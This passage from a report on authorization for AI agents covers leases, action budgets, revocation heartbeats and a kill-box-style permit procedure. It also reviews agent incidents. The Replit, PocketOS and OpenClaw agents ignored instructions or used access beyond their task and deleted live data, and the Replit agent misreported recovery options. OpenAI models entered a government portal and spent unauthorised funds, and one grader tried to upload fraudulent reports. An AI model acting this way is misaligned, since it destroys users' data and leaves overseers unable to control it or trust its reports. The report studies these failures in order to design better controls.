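The main agent may give sub-agent A its lease, because no part of that lease is wider than the main agent's own. Sub-agent B's lease has the smallest budget but would let B read the password file, which the main agent cannot read, so the system must refuse it. The system could instead issue a lease limited to what both B's lease and the main agent's allow, which would let B read the test folder five times. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) likewise sets a security goal that authority can only narrow each time one agent passes it to another.

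The user also fixes a maximum set of permissions, *B*. If the agent's work seems to call for permissions *P*, it gets only those that are also in *B* (*P ∩ B*). Good test results might justify letting the agent use more of *B*, but nothing the agent does can expand *B* itself, because an agent that produces its own evidence would otherwise be helping to decide its own permissions.

Zhang and Zhang add a list of changes after which a lease may stay in force. If a coding agent moves from testing to publishing and the list does not include that move, a monitor suspends the lease, even though the agent has the same model, tools and files as before. Their proof that an agent cannot exceed its ceiling assumes that the monitor sees every action and correctly judges what each tool can do. The person who sets the ceiling can still set it too high, and Zhang and Zhang have not yet tested how often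 suspensions would interrupt harmless work.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested leases that end once their purpose is fulfilled. In one task, an agent could edit a second file only while passing a setting from one part of a program to another. When the tests passed, the system withdrew the permission and removed it from the agent's list of options. It then rejected all ten attempts to reuse a withdrawn permission, while a system that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten. The numbers are small, and a person had to write down in advance which event would end each permission.

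*LeaseGuard* uses leases for deconfliction. A lease records that a task is using a file, a process or a share of a machine's capacity. If another agent tries to take a destructive action on that resource, a broker refuses unless the agent has a specific override, and may suggest an alternative. The broker also checks whether the task holding the lease is still healthy, so that a crashed program does not block other agents.

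### Fifteen minutes or twenty actions?

Suppose an agent takes ten actions a second and receives a 15-minute credential. If the reason for the credential disappears a moment later but nobody cancels it, the agent can take about 10 × 900 = 9,000 more actions before it expires. With a budget of 20 actions, the agent would have to stop after two seconds.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives a general rule for how many unauthorized actions an agent can take. Under a time limit, the maximum is the rate at which it acts multiplied by the life of its credential. Under a budget of *n* actions, the maximum is *n*, or *n − k* if the agent has already used *k* of them.

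| Actions a second | 15-minute credential | 40-second credential | Budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 400 | 20 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 4,000 | 20 |

Parakhin also simulated an agent that took 100 actions per unit of time. A credential lasting 60 units allowed 6,000 unauthorized actions. Sending a cancellation immediately still allowed 500, because the message took five units to arrive. A budget of 50 actions limited the total to 50. The simulation follows directly from the formulas, so it confirms the arithmetic but does not show how real agents behave.

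Small budgets need frequent renewal. An agent taking ten actions a second would use up a budget of 20 actions 450 times in 15 minutes, far too often for a person to approve each renewal. A program can approve them instead, but only if it can detect when the reason for the permission no longer applies. If it grants every request without checking, the agent can still take all 9,000 actions in that time.

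A budget applies to one permission, so 50 sub-agents with 20 actions each can take 1,000 actions in total. It also treats all actions alike, although deleting one database may do more harm than reading 9,000 files. A separate budget for each type of effect would make sense, with a budget of zero for deletions. An expiry time is still useful, since an idle agent could otherwise use its last few actions a month later.

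### Keeping a spent permission spent

A budget fails if the agent can get a new one for the same approval. Suppose a user approves a single transfer of $500. The bank makes the transfer, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. A system that records only that the first token has been used may issue a second, and the bank pays twice.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents repeat a request in this way in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. They ran models from three families on 282 risky actions and made the outcome of each action uncertain. In 10,152 runs, the agents made an equivalent request again 39.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 58 per cent when a confirmation got lost and 24 per cent after a handover or restart. The agents were not under attack. Retrying is often sensible, so the limit has to allow for it.

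CapLease, a research system, keeps a permanent record of the approved action and the user's confirmation. Before acting, it marks the permission as in use, which only one request can do. It then sends the action with a fixed reference number. If the agent crashes and tries again, the system sends the same number, and the receiving service returns the earlier result without repeating the action.

CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests, including 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted programs at awkward moments. An ordinary server that kept the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the records, not from a special kind of token. A receiving service that ignores the reference number may still pay twice.

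An agent's budget can also reset when the agent changes itself or an operator restores a saved copy, if the system counts each version's actions separately. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes keeping one ledger for all versions of an agent. In one test, an agent had used 90 of 100 units before its replacement took over, and the replacement received only the remaining ten. When an agent splits in two, the copies must share what is left of its budget.

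The ledger gave the right answer in all 32 test cases. A simpler rule that checked each new version against a fixed limit got 29 right, but it missed cases such as two copies each claiming the full budget. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the result shows that the design works as they intended, but not that it covers everything an agent might do.

### Ending a sub-agent's authority

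Agents often hand parts of a task to sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that these sub-agents may keep running unnoticed after an operator shuts down the main agent.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual ways of stopping an agent are not enough. Even after an operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its program end, a worker on another company's server can still act on a message the agent may have already queued there. In the paper's tests, the late action went through when the operator only cancelled the task, or when the issuer stopped granting new permissions but the receiving service did nothing. The service rejected the action when it had its own barrier.

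Under Zhu and Wang's proposal, an operator could declare that an agent's authority has ended only after every service involved has set up its barrier and accounted for any messages in transit. If one service does not answer, the result is "indeterminate". Staff who close a kill box early face the same problem when a crew does not reply.

Deochake's method cuts off sub-agents without a stop message. The main agent signs a short "heartbeat" every ten seconds and sends it to its sub-agents. Each sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it uses a tool, and the tool checks the heartbeat's age against its own clock. If heartbeats expire after 30 seconds, sub-agents lose access at most 40 seconds after the main agent stops, plus any error in the clocks. The longest delay measured with these settings was 39.2 seconds.

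Deochake shut down the main agent in a test with five working sub-agents. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the sub-agents made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds, and at that rate would have made about 14,000 by the time the tokens expired. With heartbeats and a shorter limit, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. Deochake calls this a ninetyfold improvement over one-hour tokens. It is about a sevenfold improvement over the five-minute certificates that some companies already use.

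Tools refuse requests when heartbeats stop arriving, so a network fault can also stop sub-agents that are working properly. In a simulation that lost one heartbeat in ten, tools wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests. A tool whose clock runs 30 seconds slow will accept old heartbeats for up to 70 seconds. Somebody still has to notice that the main agent has gone wrong and shut it down, because it keeps sending heartbeats until then.

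Some systems use heartbeats only to report on agents. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a server marks an agent as unreachable if it receives no heartbeat for two and a half times the agreed interval, and notifies anyone watching. Marking the agent as unreachable does not revoke its permissions, and an agent that has lost its connection to the status server may still be connected to a database.

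### Robotaxis and drones

A robotaxi's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers built it to drive. In 2022, for example, California allowed Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, to charge for driverless rides on certain San Francisco streets. The permit covered rides between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, but not in heavy rain or fog.

The car can check the streets and hours against a map and a clock, but it has to detect fog with its own sensors, perhaps halfway through a journey. If conditions move outside the domain, it is supposed to stop safely. Failing closed is not always harmless on a road, because a stopped car may still block a fire engine.

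Temporary limits reach the cars through the company that runs them. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can send the company a message marking out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, and a car in heavy traffic may need longer to get out. The American manuals on kill boxes set no such deadline.

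A drone's geofence compares its satellite position with a stored map of restricted airspace. The maker decides how strictly to enforce it. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, replaced most of its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. European rules require many drones to warn their pilots about restricted airspace, but somebody has to load current airspace data first.

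The US Federal Aviation Administration announces temporary flight restrictions, such as those around a wildfire, in notices that drone pilots are responsible for checking. An app can download the restrictions and show them on a map. But if a restriction begins after take-off, or the pilot's phone has no signal near the fire, the drone may fly into the restricted area without any warning to the pilot.

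## Have AI agents' fences failed in the same ways?

Some have failed in the same ways. In several incidents since July 2025, a company relied on a limit that no system enforced, or gave an agent more access than anyone had intended. In San Francisco, a limit worked as designed but stopped too many cars at once. The resulting data loss, interrupted services and blocked streets were far less serious than the deaths at Kunduz or Minab.

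### A freeze that existed only in the chat

Replit users describe the software they want, and an AI agent writes and runs it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent on his own app when he declared a "code and action freeze". According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) reports that he also required it to show him every proposed change before making it.

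The agent ran commands despite the freeze and wiped the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin was relying on the agent to keep following his instructions and, perhaps without thinking about it, on a separation between development, where programmers try things out, and production, the live version that people use. Neither protected him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible".

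When Lemkin tried to recover the data, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. He later recovered the data himself, but a user who believed the agent might have given up. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. The guide also said that the rollback affected the "development environment", so a user who had lost live data could reasonably have doubted that it applied. Lemkin also said that the agent had made up reports and user data. An operator in this position has to check the state of the system using a source other than the agent.

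The agent also said it had "panicked" when the database returned empty results. This is weak evidence of why it ran the commands, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation. The explanation can read like a confession without describing what led to the commands. It is much clearer that Replit's system accepted them.

Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases and improving its rollback. It also began work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. The separation is probably the most valuable change, because it would have protected Lemkin's data even from an agent that ignored every instruction. The planning mode comes closer to a real freeze, if the platform enforces it.

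### Access that was wider than anyone expected

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. Car rental firms use PocketOS's software for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder described what happened in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

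The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token from a file unrelated to the agent's task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and nobody there knew it could also delete live data.

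The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That explanation deserves the same caution as Replit's, but the guess it describes was wrong, because the volume held the live database.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups inside the volume, so these appeared to have been deleted too. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

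*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Crane contacting Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. As with Replit, the data was recoverable even though its owner had good reason to think it was lost.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether users could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect gave full control, and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway replied (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) that narrower tokens did exist, including some for a single project. But it conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed.

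Railway seems to be right that PocketOS could have had a narrower token, but it might not have prevented the deletion. The token levels that Abdelwahab lists differ mainly in whether a token works across one account, one workspace or one project. A token for the right project could presumably still have deleted that project's data, unless it was also limited to staging. Crane also wanted tokens limited by type of operation. A token that could only change domains could not have deleted a volume anywhere.

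Railway had another safeguard, but it did not apply to the agent's command. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion before it took effect. Programs could also send commands to Railway directly, and an older route for doing so deleted volumes at once. Scripts had long used this direct access without asking for confirmation, and the agent did the same.

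Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every route and to the backups, and has promised to review how it explains tokens. Crane wants services to go further and require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Unlike a confirmation, a delay doesn't rely on a busy person reading a request carefully. Somebody must notice the deletion within two days, but PocketOS's customers noticed by the next morning.

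The agent also had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing", which also describes Lemkin's freeze.

#### Amazon: user error or AI error?

Amazon accepts that one of its AI tools was involved in an outage in December 2025 but denies that the tool was to blame. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let its coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. According to The Standard's account of that report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

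In its published response, Amazon called the interruption brief and attributed it to a misconfigured role, or set of permissions. It said that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud was "entirely false".

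An agent's fence consists largely of access controls, so an access problem can also be a failure of the fence. According to The Decoder, the company said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and described the incident as an access problem, "not an AI autonomy issue". If the role allowed more than anyone expected, the fence was in the wrong place, regardless of whether the agent made a good decision.

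Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But the role only limited how much damage was possible. It does not explain why anyone, or anything, would choose to delete the environment, and that choice determined how much damage occurred. Abdelwahab makes the related point about PocketOS that a person who types a command knows why, while an agent works from its own interpretation of the task, which can drift. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't test this without its internal records.

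By default, Kiro requests authorization before it acts. This helps only if the engineer leaves the setting on and understands what the proposed change will remove. Amazon later required peer review for access to production systems, so a second person can now question a role that is too broad.

### When many cars ask for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When the system's confidence is lower, a car may also send the company a request to confirm its choice before it crosses.

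The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But confirmation requests rose sharply and formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

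The confirmation rule depended on someone being free to answer. Waymo had introduced it as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked during smaller power cuts. A broken traffic light affects a few cars, but a citywide power cut can lead many to request confirmation at the same time.

A queue can form quickly. Suppose ten people answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 20 a minute. At five requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises the rate to 26 a minute, the queue grows by six a minute. After half an hour, 180 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait nine minutes. A real queue would grow more slowly once many cars had stopped, because a waiting car makes no new requests, but it can block the cars behind it.

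Some of those cars were also Waymo's. An analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear a jam like that, staff might have to move particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo paused its service in the area as city officials urged people to stay off the streets. It had its cars pull over and brought them back to depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic. Unlike Carey's jammed drones, the cars could still receive commands.

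Waymo is now sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should mean fewer stalled cars, but it also removes some human checks when junctions are crowded and police are directing traffic by hand. Waymo could instead keep the checks and have more people on call, but the cost would be hard to justify for a few days a year. Its account gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so outsiders can't easily judge which choice is safer.

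### OpenAI's disclosures

In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began publishing reports on cases in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with the first six. By mid-October it had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI had often taken months to discover or disclose them.

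On 19 June, an internal OpenAI model that was researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read both public and non-public files. Anthony Albanese said at a press conference on 24 September that investigators did not believe the model had reached any personal information, though they were still looking (Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026)).

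OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges in its apology that the model was in internal training and evaluation at the time. The company had let models use the live internet during this work, and apparently expected a model with a research task to use only what websites offered the public.

In at least two of the other disclosed cases, a model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or whether it had permission, but the model went ahead. One model paid with funds its testers had not given it. A fence that relies on an agent to stop when in doubt would have failed in these cases.

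The way the models' work was scored may have made this worse. Forlini reports that in one case the automated grader did not consistently treat unauthorized behaviour as a problem. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program misses cheating and rewards the result, training makes the model more likely to cheat again. If so, a gap in the grading can weaken a model's restraint in later tasks, including tasks with different fences.

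News of the Medicare breach reached the Australian government slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows its progress through emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs |
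| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

The agency therefore went 83 days without a warning about a weakness in its system. OpenAI knew for the last four weeks of that period. It emailed the right agency, but the email did not at first reach anyone ready to act on it, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials.

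OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, extended its monitoring to all of that work and improved its grading. The block limits the models from outside instead of relying on them to behave as expected, although it may also give them less practice on real websites before release. Models that check other agents need fences too, as the most recent incident showed. On 6 October, one of the automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

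### How closely do they resemble the military failures?

PocketOS appears twice in this table because two separate safeguards failed.

| Incident | What the fence took for granted | Nearest military failure | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A freeze written in the chat would stop changes to live data | A limit that existed only on paper: the kill box that the manual described but the airspace software had no code for | Close. People had announced a measure that the computers did not carry out. Nobody has traced an attack to the missing code, however |
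| PocketOS, April 2026: the volume | Deleting it would affect only the staging copy | An area wrongly thought empty: the ground north of the canal at Nasiriyah | Close. In both cases, a destructive action hit the actor's own side because of an unchecked belief about what was there |
| PocketOS, April 2026: the 48-hour delay | Customers would have time to undo a deletion | An exemption that did not reach the actor: the no-strike list at Kunduz | Fairly close. The protection existed in one system but was missing from the one in use |
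| Amazon, December 2025 | The engineer's role allowed only the changes that people expected | A limit that existed only on paper: the higher approval that the air controller at Nasiriyah needed but did not get | Loose. The controller exceeded his authority, whereas the engineer's role really did allow the change |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Someone would be free to answer each request | No good match. The handovers that AWACS crews dropped over northern Iraq also suited ordinary days better than unusual ones | The cars stopped when they were unsure, while the F-15 pilots fired |
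| OpenAI and Medicare, June 2026 | A model researching public data would keep to public data | No good match. Before Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data | The commanders had authority to approve targets, but the model had none over the portal |

None of the agents acted on an out-of-date record like the one that listed the Minab school as a military building. Waymo's confirmation rule was old, but it covered when to ask for help and contained no false information about a place. Stale records may still be a common problem for agents that goes unreported, because an agent that reads an old file and makes a small mistake is unlikely to make the news.

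These incidents cannot show how often fences fail. The public knows about Replit and PocketOS because two founders posted about them, and about Waymo because the stopped cars were visible in the street. Many similar failures may have stayed inside companies, while a vast number of agent tasks presumably ended without trouble. OpenAI's 19 incidents among the billions of runs it reviewed don't give a meaningful failure rate either, because the company chose which cases to publish and many of the runs may have given the agent no opportunity to do harm.

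Calculating a failure rate requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which one could have happened, for agents with similar access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and which records developers and deployers should keep for investigators. Better reports would help explain each failure, but companies would also have to count the tasks in which the fence held to calculate a rate.

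## What would a kill-box procedure for an AI agent look like, and where would it fall short?

Lemkin assumed that Replit's agent could not reach live data, and PocketOS assumed that its token could only manage web domains. Nobody seems to have had the job of testing either assumption before the agent started work. Military staffs settle some questions of this kind before they open a kill box, and the procedure below adapts their steps to a software agent. The procedure is this report's own synthesis, and no army or company has tested it. The people, times and rates in the example are imaginary.

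The procedure also borrows from a civilian practice, the permit to work, which chemical plants and oil platforms issue before dangerous maintenance such as welding near a fuel tank. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains in *Permits to work* (2025) that a permit lets certain people do one specific job within a set time, after someone has assessed the risks.

### One night's order

An online shop wants to move 600,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The old records are untidy, so the shop uses an AI agent that can work out how each address fits the new layout. The agent copies 500 records at a time, and each batch takes about six seconds, so the 1,200 batches will take about two hours.

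In July 2026 the Russian trade site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups had saved only part of the data.

The shop's staff write an order for a zone called Alder:

| Part of the order | Zone Alder |
|---|---|
| Establishing authority | The head of customer data |
| Parties consulted | The database, website, messaging, backup and billing teams, the support desk, the privacy officer, and a delivery firm that reads addresses from the old database |
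| Area | The old database, the new database and one log folder |
| Permitted effects | Read old records, add new ones and write log entries, up to a total of 1,300 batches |
| No-go areas inside | Payment cards, records that a court has told the shop to preserve, customers who have asked for deletion, and all backups |
| Opening and closing | 0100 to 0400 |

The head of customer data approves the order, rather than the project manager, who has a deadline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this separation because a reviewer who benefits from the agent's output has a reason not to intervene. Anyone on the list of consulted parties may suspend the zone, but only the head of customer data may open or extend it. Military zones likewise require a higher rank to allow an action than to forbid it.

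Each party knows something the others may not. The billing team knows that its 0500 run needs a working database. The support desk will be the first to hear from confused customers. The delivery firm knows whether its drivers will have addresses in the morning.

The order does not allow the agent to delete anything. Removing the old records is a separate job for a later month, with a person approving each deletion. Until then the shop keeps relying on the old database, so if the agent stops halfway or makes mistakes, staff can throw the new copy away. Similarly, HSE says in *Why are permit to work systems important?* that if a job will not fit into one shift, workers should leave it in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next shift.

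Engineers load the list of no-go areas into the database service before issuing the agent's permission. If the list is missing, the service refuses every write.

### Seven assumptions, each with an owner

The order also lists the zone assumptions, which must be true for the permission to be safe. Each assumption has an owner, a method of checking and a maximum age. If an assumption passes its maximum age, the zone must close until someone checks it again.

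| Assumption | Owner | Method of checking | How often it changes, on average | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is connected to the two databases named in the order | Database team | The database service compares each database's fixed identifier with the order | Not estimated | None: checked at every write |
| Nobody is changing the old records | Website team | The service locks them and confirms the lock | Not estimated | None: checked at every write |
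| The list of no-go records is complete | Privacy officer | A program reloads it from the legal and customer-request systems | Once in 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| The duty engineer can stop the agent | Duty engineer | The engineer answers a prompt on the phone that has the stop button | Once in 50 hours | 30 minutes |
| Both databases have the expected layout | Database team | A program compares them with a stored description | Once a month | 7 hours |
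| The new database sends nothing to customers | Messaging team | Staff add a dummy customer and watch for a message | Once a month | 7 hours |
| Staff can restore the old database | Backup team | Staff restore this evening's copy on a spare machine and count the records | Once a year | 3 days |

The agent does none of these checks itself.

The list includes a stop button because of an accident with an email agent. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let the agent OpenClaw look through her inbox in February 2026. She told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. It began deleting emails anyway, apparently after the instruction dropped out of its working memory. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

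Staff test the backup by restoring it, since an untested backup may not work. An agent with access to a production server wiped a television show's finished season weeks before release, erasing months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

Enforcing a condition is safer than checking it. When the shop locks the old records, the database prevents anyone from changing them, but customers then have to wait until morning to correct an address. Staff can't lock everything, so for the remaining conditions they have to decide how recent a check must be.

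### The arithmetic of stale facts

The maximum ages come from a model that search engines use to decide how often to revisit web pages. A search engine keeps a copy of each page and needs to know how likely the original is to have changed since it was copied. *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019) dates one early use of the model for this purpose to 1998.

Suppose a fact changes at random moments, at an average rate *r*, and someone confirmed it a time *a* ago. Divide that time into *n* very short pieces. The chance of a change in any one piece is about *ra/n*, so the chance of no change in all of them is (1 − *ra/n*)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches exp(−*ra*). The chance that the fact is now out of date is therefore

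*P* = 1 − exp(−*ra*).

Strictly, this is the chance of at least one change. A fact that changes and then changes back will be true again.

| Average time between changes | Chance of a change after 6 minutes | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | Age at which the chance reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 6 minutes |
| 50 hours | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 30 minutes |
| 1 month | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 7 hours |

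Staff set a maximum age by solving the formula for *a*. If they accept a chance *p* that the fact has changed, the limit is *a* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*r*. Alder's maximum ages use *p* = 1 per cent, with some rounding down.

If five independent facts have all reached their maximum age, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having changed, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2025) uses the general rule that the rates of independent processes add. Adding the rates for Alder's five age-limited facts gives about one change every eight hours, so on roughly three nights in ten at least one of them will change while the zone is open.

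Checks limit how long the agent works on a false assumption, but they can't prevent the changes that make it false. If a fact changes just after a check, the agent can copy 30,000 records before the next check six minutes later. With hourly checks, it could copy 300,000, which is half the job.

#### When the formula misleads

Changes often have causes that the formula leaves out, including the agent's own actions. Santos-Grueiro gave five models two changes to make to the same record, both approved for version 7. All five sent the changes together. The first change produced version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval, but a system without a final check made it anyway every time. An agent filling a new database may likewise use up the disk space that someone confirmed an hour earlier. Facts that the agent can alter need a check after each of its actions, however rarely they usually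 change.

An announcement can have the same effect. If the shop emails all its customers at midnight that their accounts are moving, some will reply asking for deletion. Requests that normally arrive once in ten hours might then arrive once a minute, and a six-minute-old list would have a 99.8 per cent chance of being out of date. Armies have faced a similar problem, because a leaflet telling villagers to leave changes who is on the roads.

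Scheduled changes aren't random either. If another program switches on customer messages at 0200 every night, a check at 0159 is out of date a minute later. A single faulty software release might also change the layout and switch on messages at the same time, so the two facts would not be independent and their rates would not simply add.

The formula also assumes that the fact was true when someone last checked it. Reviewing the same old record more often would not have saved the school in Minab.

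A company could ask owners to report changes so that it can check less often. Busa-Fekete and colleagues studied web pages whose sites were supposed to report every change. Fewer than half the changes came with a notice, and fewer than one notice in five matched a real change. Notices still help a little. If they cover half of all changes, the chance that a fact has changed after an hour without a notice is 4.9 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if there are no notices.

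### Open, suspended and closed

The database service keeps track of Alder's state, so the agent cannot change it. While the zone is open, the agent may carry out the permitted effects. The service suspends the zone as soon as a check fails or is overdue, or when one of the consulted parties asks. The procedure then fails closed, as in Carey's scheme for drones, and the agent may report its progress but may not read or write customer records.

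The duty engineer may reopen a suspended zone after repeating every check. If that takes more than 30 minutes, the zone closes. Nobody can reopen a closed zone, so a team that wants to continue must write a new order under a new name, as with a kill box.

Suppose that at 0230 customers tell the support desk they are getting welcome messages from a shop they joined years ago. Somebody has switched on messaging in the new database. The messaging team's last check was 90 minutes old, well within its limit, and the formula put the chance that the fact had changed at only 0.2 per cent. The desk suspends the zone at 0231, and at 0240 the duty engineer decides to close it for the night.

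When the suspension arrives, the agent has sent 300 of the 500 records in its current batch. The database treats each batch as a transaction, keeping either all of its records or none, so it discards the 300. Batches it has already accepted stay in the new copy. Nobody can recall the messages, and the shop has to apologize for them.

Some permissions may still be in transit between services. Alder uses the single-use reservations that Santos-Grueiro proposes, and the longest delay is a reservation's lifetime plus twice the largest clock error. If reservations last ten seconds and no clock is wrong by more than half a second, the duty engineer should wait 11 seconds before reporting that the zone is closed.

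The closing message goes to everyone who received the opening message, and each service that could still carry out the agent's actions has to confirm that it has stopped accepting them. If a service does not answer, the agent must treat the zone as closed, while the billing team treats it as open. The team waits to start its 0500 run, just as the patrol in the earlier example waited outside kill box Heron.

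The work still has to be checked after the zone closes. Under HSE's rules, the person who issued a permit must declare the equipment ready for normal use before it goes back into service. After a successful night, a program compares the number of records in the two databases, and a member of staff reads some of them to see whether the addresses make sense. Someone who reads 100 random records has about a 37 per cent chance of missing an error that affects one record in 100, so a sample of several hundred is better. The head of customer data lets the shop start using the new database only after these checks.

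### Which earlier failures would it have caught?

The table applies the same rules to the failures described earlier, with a commander or company in place of the head of customer data.

| Failure | Would the procedure have caught it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free-fire zones, Vietnam | Probably not | The Army knew that people had stayed in the Song Ve Valley and declared the zone anyway |
| Qana, 2006 | Possibly | A warning would not have counted as a check that families had left |
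| The yellow line, Gaza | No | Staff can confirm that their own units know where a boundary is, but not that a family does |
| Northern Iraq, 1994 | Probably | The Army's coordination centre would have owned the assumption that the zone was empty, and knew that helicopters were in it |
| Nasiriyah, 2003 | Possibly | Company C would have had to confirm its position, over unreliable radios |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Probably | An aircraft without the no-strike list could not have received permission to fire |
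| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Unclear | Proof that the cell had read the plan would have explained the cars, but the cell believed gunmen had taken them |
| Minab, 2026 | Probably, if nobody could override it | The age of the record would have blocked the strike until someone took a fresh look |
| Replit, 2025 | Probably | The database would have refused the deletion |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Only in part | A narrow permission is no help if the agent can find a broader one in another file |
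| Amazon, 2025 | Possibly | Somebody would have had to list deletion as a permitted effect, though a hurried engineer might have done so |
| Waymo, 2025 | No | More checks would have stopped more cars |
| OpenAI and Medicare, 2026 | Unclear | Staff might have listed the portal as a public source, and its weakness would still have let the model in |

These results are weak evidence for the procedure. Rules built from a list of failures will catch many of those failures, and it is easy to assume in hindsight that people would have followed the rules. A fair test would use accidents that the designer had not studied.

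Some of the successes would also have carried risks. At Kunduz, the crew left early because they thought troops were under attack. If they had been right, a rule that kept them from firing without the list could have gotten troops killed. Commanders would be tempted to add an override for emergencies, and they might use it to bypass the rule, as some reportedly bypassed warnings before Minab.

The procedure is weakest when the authority using it does not want to know what is in the area. It can require a commander to sign a statement that no civilians are in a valley, which would help a later inquiry, but it can't force the commander to check.

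### Effects that ignore distance

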